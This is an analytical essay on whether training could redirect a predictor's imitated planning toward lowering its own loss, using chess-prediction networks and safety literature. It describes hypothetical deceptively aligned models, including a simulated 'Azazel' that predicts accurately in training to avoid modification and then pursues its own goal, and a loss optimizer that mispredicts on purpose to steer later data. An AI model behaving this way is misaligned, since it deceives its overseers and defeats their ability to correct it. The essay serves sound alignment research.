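# Can gradient descent turn a predictor's imitation of planners into a search for lower predictive loss?

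## What would it mean to redirect a predictor's planning?

A neural network can learn to predict what people will do from records of what they have done. For example, a network might read the moves of a chess game between two amateurs and give a probability to each move White could play next. In one position, White can take an undefended pawn with the queen, trade queens, or give up a knight for an attack that wins after five precise moves. A strong player would give up the knight, but this amateur checks whether Black can take the queen after it captures the pawn, finds that Black cannot, and looks no further. A network that ran the same check and stopped at the same point could predict the pawn capture well.

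The network in this example is a predictor, a model that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) or to the next action of an agent. White is the modelled planner, and the network's rerun of White's reasoning is imitated planning. Some AI safety researchers worry that further training could cause redirection, in which computation that used to compare moves by White's prospects instead selects by the network's own prediction error.

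Chess predictors of this kind exist. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes per game. Every possible move is a token, and two tokens at the start of a game give the players' ratings, so the same network can predict different moves for a beginner and an expert in the same position. On 884,049 test positions, Allie's top guess matched the human's move 55.7% of the time. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, reached 57.1% on the same positions with a smaller network, Maia-3. They also found that accuracy rose substantially when the network received the seven previous positions as well as the current one. This fits their reasoning that players form plans, which earlier moves can reveal.

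Predicting planners does not require planning, though. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) sorted players into seven skill groups and used n-gram models, which predict the next move from how often each move followed the last few in past games. These models beat the benchmark by up to 39.1%, although they do not search through possible replies. Good predictions alone therefore do not establish that a particular predictor works by imitated planning.

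### How training scores a prediction

The score is the predictive loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what actually came next. Suppose the network gives 0.60 to the pawn grab, 0.30 to the queen trade and 0.10 to the knight sacrifice. With natural logarithms, its loss is 0.51 if White grabs the pawn, 1.20 if White trades queens and 2.30 if White gives up the knight. The loss would be zero if the network gave a probability of 1 to the move White plays, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

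If players like this one really do choose in those proportions, the network's loss averages 0.90. A more confident network that gave the pawn grab a probability of 0.90 and each alternative 0.05 would average 1.26, even though its top guess is the same. No other probabilities give a lower average loss than the true proportions, which makes this loss a "proper scoring rule". So even a network that could work out the strongest move predicts an inconsistent player best by spreading probability across the moves.

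Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting a network's weights, the numbers inside it that its output depends on. Allie has 355 million of them. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss (the gradient), then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If White traded queens and the network had given the trade a probability of 0.30, one update might raise that to 0.31, and the loss on the position would fall from 1.20 to 1.17. Zhang and colleagues ran two million such updates.

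The network is trained with teacher forcing, which means that each prediction starts from the true preceding text, whatever the model predicted before. Suppose the network favoured the pawn grab but White traded queens. The network must next predict Black's reply to the trade, because the trade is what the record contains. GPT-type language models are trained the same way. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) splits the sentence "The answer is a question" into four exercises for such a model. The right completion is "answer" after "The", "is" after "The answer", and so on. A wrong guess at the second word doesn't change the third exercise.

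When people use the finished network, however, a program draws a move or a word from the network's probabilities, adds it to the record, and runs the network again on the extended record.

### Search and mesa-optimizers

Search, in the broad sense, is computation that compares candidates by some criterion and selects among them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer more strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it runs no search, although the person who designed it did.

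Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition, since it searches through possible weights. It may sometimes produce a network that runs its own search with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta") and call gradient descent the base optimizer. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it.

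Hubinger and colleagues also separate a system's purpose from its goal. The purpose is whatever training selected the system for. The goal is whatever the system's own search optimizes for, and a system that runs no search has none. In these terms, every predictor has low loss as its purpose, and the question of redirection is whether low loss could also become the goal of a search inside the predictor.

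Imitating a planner does not by itself make a network search for lower predictive loss. A network that predicts a chess game by searching through White's options compares moves by White's prospects, then uses the result as evidence about what White will do. Its output is a set of probabilities, which it need not have compared with any other set. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-objective" for the criterion by which a mesa-optimizer selects among its own possible outputs. So a network could contain a real search for good chess moves and still have no mesa-objective.

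Because the definition concerns internals, behaviour is a poor guide to whether a network meets it. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger described a network trained on mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit. A network that heads for the exit and one that heads for the arrow behave identically until someone moves the arrow. He said that a network with an internal objective and one with a bundle of heuristics can likewise produce the same results throughout training. Two chess predictors could both give probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, one by counting and the other by searching, and nobody could tell which was which from a match rate of 57.1%.

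### The simulator and the player it simulates

A network that predicts a player who is trying to win is not necessarily trying to win itself. *Simulators* calls the trained network the simulator and the characters whose behaviour it generates simulacra, or simulated agents. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam. When the student fails, nobody concludes that physics has not mastered the course material. Similarly, if Allie predicts a beginner's blunder, the mistake should be attributed to the beginner rather than to Allie.

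From this, janus derives the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. In chess, for example, one network predicts both White and Black, even though they want opposite results.

The post *no really it predicts next tokens* gives an extreme case, in which a predictor is certain it will be permanently shut down unless its next token is "no", but the character it is predicting would start singing a pop song. According to the post, the predictor outputs the first token of the song. That describes an ideal predictor, and whether training produces one is the question in dispute. The essay is more careful, because a footnote makes its thesis conditional on prediction also being the network's internal objective.

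People also disagree about how much the word "simulator" explains. In the comments under the essay, Oliver Habryka objected that readers had taken it as an account of the computation inside language models. He expects that a lot of that computation doesn't simulate anyone. Rohin Shah replied that he finds the idea useful for guessing what a model will output before any fine-tuning, but that he makes no claim about how the model produces that output. Shah's reading is safer, because calling Allie a simulator of White does not settle whether anything in Allie resembles White's thinking.

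### Three objectives, one chess position

Suppose a search inside the network determines its output probabilities. The search's criterion could be the modelled planner's goal, the loss on the current token, or the total loss over many predictions. In the amateur's position, each criterion gives a different answer. The figures are invented for illustration.

| What the search selects by | Pawn grab | Queen trade | Knight sacrifice | Average loss on this move |
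|---|---|---|---|---|
| White's chance of winning | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.71 |
| Loss on this move | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Total loss, when predictions affect the game | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.13 |

A search for White's victory, if it goes deep enough, finds the knight sacrifice. This is excellent chess and a terrible forecast, with three times the loss of the true proportions. (Cut off at the amateur's depth, the same search would settle on the pawn grab, which is why it can be useful as an ingredient of prediction.)

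Experiments with Allie give some idea of how much improving at winning can differ from improving at predicting human moves. Zhang and colleagues added a tree search during play, using a program outside the network that tries out continuations and favours those likely to win. Against opponents rated 2500, roughly grandmaster level, Allie came much closer to an even match with the search than without it. But Monroe and colleagues report that the search raised the share of human moves matched only from 55.7% to 55.9%, with a margin of 0.1 points on each figure.

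A single-step loss optimizer is a predictor whose internal search aims only to lower the loss on the token it is predicting. It compares candidate predictions, and uses White's desire to win only as evidence about which prediction is best. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the safety of predictors, lists this design among the internal structures that language models might have. Such a model estimates what the training data contain and selects the output with the lowest loss under that estimate. In the chess position, it assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Any other good predictor does the same, whether or not it searches, so this form of redirection might be undetectable from ordinary predictions.

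A long-run loss optimizer tries to lower its total loss over many predictions, even if that makes some of them worse. We can see it diverge if we change the rules. White writes down an intended move, and the network's loss on this turn depends on that move. But the move played on the board is drawn at random from the network's probabilities. The amateurs continue from there, and the network predicts the next twenty moves. Its loss on those moves averages 1.0 per move after the queen trade, which simplifies the game, and 1.5 after the pawn grab or the sacrifice.

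A network that gives the true proportions has an expected loss of 0.90 now and 27 later, or 27.9 in all. If it instead assigns probability 0.90 to the queen trade, its expected loss is 2.13 now and 21 later, or about 23.1. The long-run loss optimizer therefore mispredicts White's move to steer the players into a game that is easier to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the same strategy for text, where a model gives inaccurate continuations at some steps to make later ones easier to predict. Under teacher forcing, however, the positions come from the recorded game whatever the network predicts. A bad prediction cannot bring about the queen trade, so the long-run loss optimizer has no such reason to depart from the true proportions.

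### A hidden goal is a different claim

A network might also have a goal that concerns neither chess nor prediction, and predict well only because good predictions prevent training from changing that goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. During training, such a network would give the same probabilities as the others, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A commenter on *thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, a post about what predictors might come to optimize, pointed out that a deceptively aligned network could have almost any goal.

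Discussions often conflate deception with redirection, understandably, since both can begin with the same planning machinery. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the possibility that gradient descent could repurpose the machinery for predicting people, but the result it describes is a deceptive model, and it treats the agent that maximizes long-run accuracy as mostly a variety of deceptive agent. An argument for deception does not by itself show that planning machinery will turn towards lower loss. Redirection requires predictive loss itself to become the criterion of the search, whereas deception requires a goal that reaches beyond the current prediction and a network that represents its own place in a training process.

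There are two positions on whether training can redirect a predictor's planning. One is that a network with machinery for modelling planners could, through further training, come to use that machinery to lower its own predictive loss. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* suggests something more general, that a system able to reason about optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize. The other position is that the gradient favours only faithful reproduction of the planner, including its mistakes, and so gives the machinery no new aim. Cohen and Hutter reject a broader set of accounts, in which a subroutine inside an advanced imitator takes over the imitator's behaviour to pursue its own goals.

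## Why might gradient descent reuse planning learned by imitation?

A network that predicts planners may already contain most of what it would need to plan for itself. The case for redirection starts from there and has five steps:

1. Predicting planners well takes planning machinery, so a good enough predictor of people will contain some.
2. The machinery is general, so it could work towards a different objective from the modelled planner's.
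3. Once the network has a good model of the world, the objective of predicting well takes very little extra to encode.
4. Pointing the machinery at that objective would bring the loss below what imitated planning achieves.
5. Gradient descent follows lower loss, so further training may make the connection.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that predicting people requires planning machinery and that the prediction objective is simple to encode. It assumes, without much argument, that the machinery could serve a different objective. The case also needs the claim that a search aimed at low loss would predict better than imitated planning does, which the paper does not make. Even with the machinery available, gradient descent would repurpose it only if doing so lowered the loss or, on some views of training, gave a simpler network with the same loss.

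### Nine ways a language model might work inside

The paper lists nine structures that might lie behind a language model's predictions, then discards four of them.

| Structure | How it would predict | Kept or dropped, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss | Selects the output with the lowest loss, given what it expects the training data to contain | Kept |
| Agent maximizing long-run predictive accuracy | Selects a policy for many outputs by their accuracy in total | Kept |
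| Deceptive agent trying to gain power | Predicts well for as long as that serves another goal | Kept |
| General inductor | Weighs every computable hypothesis about where its data come from | Kept |
| Predictive model of the world | Models the world and a fixed physical process that turns it into data | Kept |
| Loose collection of heuristics | Applies many rules of thumb | Dropped: predicting agents like humans should take some optimization |
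| Generative model of token transitions | Models which tokens follow which | Dropped: a good predictor has to model the world |
| Simulator with a repertoire of humans | Picks a person and simulates that person | Dropped: what people write depends on the world around them |
| Agent optimizing proxies such as correct grammar | Selects text that scores well on the proxy | Dropped: proxies eventually predict worse than real prediction does |

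These verdicts cover only models that predict well enough to handle other cognitive tasks at a human level or above. Even so, the case against heuristics is thin. It consists of one clause with no experiment behind it, and "some degree of optimization" could mean much less than planning. The n-gram chess models from the previous section predict moves without looking ahead at all, although nobody would expect them to manage other intellectual work. In its opening pages, *Conditioning Predictive Models* is less dismissive. A footnote there grants that some versions of the heuristics hypothesis are still plausible, provided they can accommodate mechanisms as complex as induction heads. (These are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.)

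The agent that minimizes cross-entropy is a single-step loss optimizer, and the agent that maximizes long-run accuracy is a long-run loss optimizer. The paper compares them with the other survivors by identifying each structure's "camera" (whatever the model keeps track of in the world) and how the model turns its expectations about the camera into an output.

A plain predictive model's camera might record whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022, and the model outputs what the camera will most likely show next. The cross-entropy agent instead predicts which examples are in the training set, supposing that it is in training, and selects the output that minimizes its expected loss on them. It has to suppose this because there is no training set to predict once people are using the finished model. The long-run agent's camera has to cover the prompts the agent will receive over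 a long period and their correct continuations.

In the amateur's chess position, the plain model and the cross-entropy agent would give the same probabilities. The agent represents the loss and selects outputs to minimize it, while the plain model outputs its predictions directly. The paper treats such differences as minor because all the procedures are fairly simple. Redirection towards single-step loss therefore looks like a small change, but its benefit is hard to see because a plain model with the same information already has the lowest average loss available.

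### The price of a prediction goal

According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a network that can already work out how likely White is to make each move would have to store almost nothing more to aim at low loss as well. Nearly all the complexity of predicting the next token lies in modelling the world, and once a model has done that, minimizing cross-entropy "should be almost trivial to encode". The goal of satisfying human preferences would take much more to encode. Even a model with perfect knowledge of the world would have to store some rule for computing human preferences from the facts, or at least for finding them in its representation of the world.

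The paper offers this as reassurance about deception. A deceptive model can store a short goal of its own, such as gaining power, instead of the goal its developers intended, and work out during training what they want to see. When the intended goal is complicated, the deceptive model has less to store, so a training process that favours simple models may favour it. Most of that advantage disappears when the intended goal is prediction, which also takes little to store. The same premise helps the case for redirection, because a network might end up storing a goal that simple.

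Specifying a predictor takes more information once the camera is included, however. The predictor needs a rule for how facts about the world turn into the data it sees, and the rule has to extend to unfamiliar cases, such as a world with no humans left to collect data. The simplest rule is probably to consider every data stream that might be the source, including streams inside computer simulations. The paper considers a predictor unsafe if it takes those simulated streams seriously, but excluding them requires extra information. A deceptive model doesn't need that information because it can adopt whichever rule brings it the most power, so the paper suggests that developers collect their data in as straightforward a way as possible.

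The argument from simplicity shows only that a loss optimizer need not be much more complicated than a plain predictor, not that it would predict any better. It also compares finished networks, whereas gradient descent has to reach them through small changes to the weights.

### Where the repurposing argument leads

Pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, does not directly reward a model for optimizing anything over the long term. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives this as a reason to expect less deception, because deception is only worthwhile for a model that cares about some future outcome. But the model has to predict people, who do pursue long-term goals, so the paper expects pre-trained models to have the machinery for long-term optimization, even if by default they use it only to predict the next token.

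The repurposing argument comes from the paper's next sentence, which suggests that once a model has this machinery, it might be fairly easy for gradient descent to "repurpose the machinery into making the model itself deceptive", so that the machinery would no longer serve only prediction. According to the paper, this could become especially likely with reinforcement learning.

The repurposing described there ends in a deceptive agent. Getting an optimizer of the loss instead requires several further conditions. The search must determine the network's own output, rather than only supply evidence about White's next move. It must select by predictive loss, not by White's goal or a new goal such as power. Something must also make training favor the resulting network over one that kept the planning machinery in its original role. For a long-run loss optimizer, the search must count the loss on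 later tokens too, which pre-training does not directly encourage.

According to another of the paper's footnotes, an agent whose goal is not prediction must either lose accuracy by pursuing that goal or predict well only to remain in training. So if a search did take control of a very accurate model's output, its goal would be either some kind of prediction or something hidden. Since the prediction goal is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, a loss optimizer would then be a serious candidate. That inference goes further than the paper does, and it gives no reason to expect that a search would take control in the first place.

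(The paper also considers predictors that search for good ways to use their own computation, which would give internal search a purpose even when there is no planner to model.)

### A task harder than being the author

Training might go beyond imitation because imitation isn't enough to predict text well. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of its examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes.

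Suppose the author picks two primes at random from the 25 below 100, gets 89 and 97, and writes their product followed by the primes, "8633, 89, 97". After reading 8633, a predictor that reruns the author's procedure gives 89 a probability of 1/25, for a loss of 3.22 (counting each number as one token). Factoring 8633, which the author never had to do, would narrow the next number to 89 or 97 and reduce the loss to 0.69.

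Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary writing. A model has to predict the results section of a scientific paper without having run the experiment, and predict on the fly what an author spent hours composing. It also has to predict people's errors, but like an actress who correctly guesses which mistakes you would make, it need not be as error-prone as the person it imitates. He concludes that predicting text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs did it by thinking the way humans do.

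If he is right, imitated planning won't always give the lowest possible loss, and training will keep rewarding computation that does more than copy the author. But that doesn't yet mean the planning is redirected toward lowering the loss. For example, a network could factor 8633 by trying primes until one divides it evenly. This search lowers the loss, but it selects primes by divisibility and doesn't have to represent the loss.

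In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, Jan Kulveit agreed that learning to predict text does not stop at human-level intelligence, but he rejected the comparison with being human. He wrote that human brains also work partly by minimizing errors in predicting sensory input, and that with unlimited resources this task is about as hard as predicting the internet. For a system with limited resources, he argued, what matters is how it divides them up. Many random errors are not worth the effort of predicting, but the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to emulate the process that produced them.

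Kulveit's point about systematic errors gives some support to the case for redirection but also weakens it. The amateur's habit of looking only one reply ahead is a systematic error, so a network with limited capacity may well predict it by running the same short check, which would give it some planning machinery. But if emulation is the efficient way to predict, training is less likely to repurpose that machinery. Kulveit expects that, depending on their limits and architectures, networks could develop either human-like thinking or very inhuman ways of predicting what humans do.

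Scott Alexander draws a similar parallel in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, where he describes a theory that the brain learns by trying to predict the next piece of sense data and builds a model of the world in the process. If anything, the parallel counts against redirection, since people whose brains learned this way generally want to win at chess rather than minimize their surprise. The parallel is loose, though, because brains also learn from rewards.

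In the same thread, Paul Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. He proposed comparing the model's answers when asked to predict how a news story will turn out with its answers when asked to predict a human reasoning step by step about the same question. If the second request gives smarter answers, then some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps humans take. He expects that in the limit a model would be smart in order to predict, and would have almost no use for the human's steps, but that AI could transform the world well before that point.

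This distinction affects where we should look for planning. If a model reasons well only when it writes out a human's steps, its planning happens in the text, spread over many predictions. Redirection needs a planning mechanism that runs inside the network during a single prediction.

In the thread, a commenter called titotal imagined a future GPT trained on every chess game played by humans and none played by computers. It would need a brilliant understanding of chess, but it would use it to model the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, and a chess engine would easily beat it. On this view, the predictor uses the extra intelligence it needs to model the player better. Again, this improvement doesn't require a search whose goal is low loss.

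One later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accused the post of a motte-and-bailey, which here means defending the modest claim that GPTs have a prediction task while appearing to have established the bold claim that GPTs *are* predictors. Another defended the post as a claim about the loss gradient, that training on text keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. This defence seems right, and on that reading the post supports part of the case for redirection, because there is often loss left to remove after a network has copied the author. The post doesn't settle whether the network removes it by searching for lower loss.

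### A schemer who predicts

Scherlis (2023), in *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, gives a vivid picture of the deceptive agent. He separates outer alignment, which fails when a system does well at a task that wasn't quite what people wanted, from inner alignment, which fails when training finds a system that does well for ulterior reasons. Either can go wrong in the characters a language model plays or in the model itself, so there are four problems:

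- Outer alignment for characters: developers reward answers that look truthful to a contractor in a hurry, and the assistant they get is a sycophant.
- Inner alignment for characters: a prompt introduces Joe, who has been uncannily right about an obscure science, and the model infers that Joe is probably a schemer trying to earn people's trust.
- Outer alignment for simulators: someone asks a pure text predictor how to solve world hunger, and it continues with twenty more hard questions.
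- Inner alignment for simulators: training finds a program that simulates a demon called Azazel, tells him he is inside a language model, and outputs whatever he wants.

Azazel wants paperclips. During training, he predicts the next token as accurately as he can so that gradient descent keeps the program. Once people rely on the model for important decisions, he stops predicting and starts pursuing paperclips. Scherlis considers this the most worrying of the four problems, partly because it might give few warning signs.

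Scherlis's story assumes that training behaves like a search through possible programs that favours simple ones. A commenter objected that a program that just predicts text would almost have to be simpler than one that simulates a genius who has some other goal and chooses to predict text. This is a strong objection on Scherlis's own terms, although *Conditioning Predictive Models* would answer that the scheming program may need a simpler "camera", the part that maps a model of the world to the data being predicted. The objection is weaker against a single-step loss optimizer, which needs only a predictor and a goal that takes almost no space to store, not a simulated genius. Still, the goal is added to a predictor that already works, so even a small increase in complexity needs a benefit to justify it.

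Other commenters doubted that language models contain this kind of machinery. One guessed that they resemble a fuzzy lookup table, in which many mostly shallow patterns match the text and each adds a prediction. Another agreed that current models probably work like that, but took this as a sign that their architecture cannot reach general intelligence, and expected more powerful architectures to support search. The two disagreed mainly about whether very capable prediction needs search, which is also where the paper's dismissal of heuristics is weakest. A third commenter was more than 90% confident that training tends towards mesa-optimization in some loose sense, but gave a 75% chance that it does not tend towards agent-like mesa-optimizers in GPT-style models without fine-tuning. This commenter's estimates are personal guesses, made without knowing of any strong evidence that training naturally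 leads to goal-directed agents.

Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, has since become less worried about pre-training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that training on a purely predictive loss should, even in the limit, give "a predictor, not an agent". He says this has stayed true through substantial scaling, though it could still break. At the start of 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pre-trained models would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment, and he has since lowered this to 1–5%. His main concern is now reinforcement learning on tasks with long horizons.

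Hubinger's estimate is about coherent misaligned models, so it is much more relevant to the deceptive agent in the sentence about repurposing than to a single-step loss optimizer, which nobody would have counted as a failure.

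## What does the gradient reward when the predictor models a planner?

*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay on building AI systems that people can correct and shut down, makes the opposing argument. Training scores a predictor only on the probabilities it gives to what comes next. If a search inside the network pursued an aim other than accurate prediction, such as winning the chess game, that aim would have to bias some of those probabilities. Biased predictions have a higher loss on average, so gradient descent would keep correcting the weights that caused the bias. The essay contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where a system may get a reward only at the end of a long task and has to work out for itself how to reach it. Predictive training scores the prediction of every token, which leaves far less room to pursue other aims.

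Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply similar reasoning to networks that imitate people in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that training pushes such a network towards behaviour indistinguishable from a human's, and that any account of how this could go wrong needs careful support at every step.

### Where the loss is lowest

Let p be the true probabilities of what comes next in some context, and q the predictor's probabilities. The expected loss is the average of −log q over outcomes drawn from p, and it splits into two parts:

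expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, the average of −log p. It measures how unpredictable the player is, and no change to the network can lower it. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one, the average of log(p/q). It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

In the amateur's chess position, the true proportions of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 have an entropy of 0.90. The overconfident network's average loss of 1.26 was that entropy plus a divergence of 0.36. Training can remove only the divergence, and can remove all of it only if the network gives the pawn grab exactly 0.60. The knight sacrifice is the best move, but giving it more than 0.10 makes the prediction worse. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's probabilities match how often the planner actually plays each move, including its mistakes.

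The same is true of whole games and texts, which are long enough for a plan to unfold. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its loss is the sum of their losses. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves that minimizing the expected next-token loss also minimizes the divergence between the data's and the model's distributions over whole sequences. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows that on texts of 1,000 tokens, lowering the average loss by 0.01 per token lowers this divergence by 10. A perfect next-token predictor would reproduce White's long plans, including the ones White abandons, without any separate reward for carrying a plan through.

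Chess predictors behave much as this suggests. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, measured how often the top choices of several programs matched the moves people played. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, matched 40.4% at the deepest search setting they tried. Their network, Maia-2, which learned from human games, matched 53.3%. Earlier Maia networks each learned from players at one rating, and which of them predicted best depended on the strength of the players being predicted. The 1100-rating network matched 51.5% of moves in the weakest group of players and 45.9% in the strongest, while the 1900-rating network matched 48.5% and 53.2%.

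### A planner that is too good

To see what the gradient does to a planner that is better than the player, suppose a player chooses between two moves worth 1 and 0, and picks each one with probability proportional to e^(β × value). This rule is called softmax, and β is its sharpness. The probability of the better move is then σ(β) = 1/(1 + e^−β). At β = 0 the player picks at random, and at a very high β it almost always picks the better move.

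This player has β = 1 and chooses the better move with probability 0.731. The predictor contains the same kind of planner but with β = 3, and it outputs that planner's move probabilities, so it assigns the better move a probability of 0.953. Its expected loss is 0.855 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), compared with 0.582 for a predictor whose planner has β = 1. Nearly all of the 0.855 nats comes from the 27% of cases in which the player picks the worse move and the overconfident predictor incurs a loss of 3.05 nats.

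The derivative of the expected loss with respect to β is σ(β) − 0.731, the predicted frequency of the better move minus its actual frequency.

| Predictor's β | Probability of the better move | Expected loss | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.609 | −0.109 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.665 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.855 | 0.222 |

At β = 3, the derivative is 0.953 − 0.731 = 0.222, so gradient descent lowers β. With a step size of 1, the first update takes β from 3 to 2.78 and the loss from 0.855 to 0.808. Further updates weaken the planner until it matches the player. If the planner starts at β = 0.5, gradient descent strengthens it, but only until it matches the player.

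This is the best case for the opposing argument. The derivative doesn't reward good moves as such, and it gives the planner no push past the player. (Imitators can still outperform their sources in actual play. A program that always chose this predictor's likeliest move would never pick the worse one.)

### Faithful outputs and faithful internals

The loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, not on how the network computes them. Suppose the predictor has two parts, a planner with sharpness b and an error model that multiplies this sharpness by a factor k to account for the player's carelessness. The output then has sharpness b × k. A predictor with b = 3 and k = 1/3 gives the better move a probability of 0.731 and has an expected loss of 0.582. A predictor with b = 1 and k = 1 has the same probability and loss, and the gradient is zero for both.

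Adding the error model also changes what descent does to a planner that is too good. From b = 3 and k = 1, the derivative is 0.222 for b and 0.665 for k, so the error model changes three times as fast. If descent takes very small steps, it ends near b = 2.85 and k = 0.35. The planner keeps 95% of its sharpness, while k falls by 65%. This shows that descent need not weaken a planner to the player's level when something else can correct its output. The specific numbers depend on how we divided up the predictor, so we can't use them to predict what real networks do.

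The planner can search deeper than the player, as well as be sharper. In the amateur's position, a predictor could find the win that follows the knight sacrifice, count how many moves it takes, and apply a learned estimate of how often players at this rating miss a win of that length. Like the actress in Yudkowsky's comparison, the predictor would be more capable than the player it imitates. It would search further than White does and still give the sacrifice a probability of 0.10.

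Some experimental evidence suggests that a network's internals can be stronger than its outputs. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, which takes the players' ratings as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which the network predicts a blunder when the ratings are low and the best move when they are high. Then they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating, so Maia-2 still represents the threat a beginner overlooks when it predicts the beginner's blunder.

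Next, they froze the rest of the network and retrained only the last layer, which turns internal activity into move predictions, to predict the best move. On new positions with ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A last layer trained only on the highest rating setting still reached 80.0% on those positions. The internal activity behind a weak prediction therefore contains most of the information needed for a strong one.

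This is good evidence that a model's outputs can be faithful to the players it predicts without its internals being faithful too, but it doesn't show that Maia-2 searches more deeply than those players. The 172 concepts describe the current board, not sequences of moves, and Maia-2 could already find the best move in the tested positions at a high rating. Jiao and colleagues also didn't find a single strong player underlying Maia-2's weak play. They trained a separate last layer for each concept, and on positions involving other concepts, these layers did worse on average than the original at all but the lowest ratings.

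Language models can show a similar split. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually still identify the correct answer, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, measured by how well a probe separated true answers from false ones.

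### One search used in many contexts

A network might keep a stronger planner than one player calls for because it also has to predict other things. Let φ be the weights of a search module that many contexts use, let w_c be the share of the training data that comes from context c, and let L_c be the expected loss in that context. The gradient on the module is

∇φ L = Σ_c w_c ∇φ L_c

Each context contributes the gradient it would produce alone, weighted by how common it is. Suppose amateurs with β = 1 supply 20% of the data and experts with β = 3 the other 80%, and one planner directly produces the predictions for both. When the planner's β is 1, the amateurs contribute nothing to the gradient because the predictions for them are already right. The experts contribute 0.8 × (0.731 − 0.953) = −0.177, so descent raises β above the amateurs' level.

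If the network also has a separate error factor for each group, it can predict both groups perfectly. For example, the planner could have a sharpness of 3, with a factor of 1 for the experts and 1/3 for the amateurs. The amateurs' games then no longer reduce the planner's sharpness, and the network plans as sharply as an expert even when it predicts those games.

The other contexts could include games between engines or worked solutions to puzzles. These could improve a module for comparing options, provided the network uses the same module for them. Maia-2 shares one encoder across players of every rating. The encoder processes the position, and the ratings then change which of its features the later layers draw on. Tang and colleagues also trained Maia-2 to predict which moves are legal, which doesn't depend on a player's rating. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* expects sharing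 to be common, because separate versions of the same machinery would compete for space in the network.

Training on many contexts can produce a search far stronger than any particular player needs, but the stronger search may still have the same criterion. In chess, it helps to rank moves by the prospects of the player about to move, and a module that did this very well would still be ranking chess moves. Redirection would require the module to select by predictive loss instead. If a small change to the weights doesn't lower the loss in any context, it can't lower the weighted sum of those losses, so sharing the module across contexts doesn't create an incentive for redirection that was missing from every context.

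### Limited capacity

A network that is too small to keep a separate error factor for each group has to use one β for everyone. In the example with 20% amateurs and 80% experts, descent stops at β = 2.29, where the network gives the better move a probability of 0.908 whoever is playing. At that point the amateurs' term in the gradient is +0.035 and the experts' term is −0.035, so they cancel. The network predicts that amateurs will play much better than they do, and further training won't fix this.

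Calibration, a common test of predictions, would not reveal this error. Across both groups, players choose the better move 90.8% of the time, so the network's probabilities exactly match the observed frequencies. The error would show up only if someone checked the amateurs separately.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model's confidence in its most likely answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence would lower the loss. For example, if a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence on those questions would lower the loss. They argue that pre-training removes such errors when the network can easily correct them.

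Their experiments, more than 650 evaluations of language models, mostly support this. Nearly all the models with only pre-training were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but such models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step first. Nakkiran and colleagues had anticipated this possibility, since a model can't easily adjust its confidence from the start if it can't predict where its reasoning will lead. A planner's bias could persist for the same reason, if correcting it took computation the network can't easily do.

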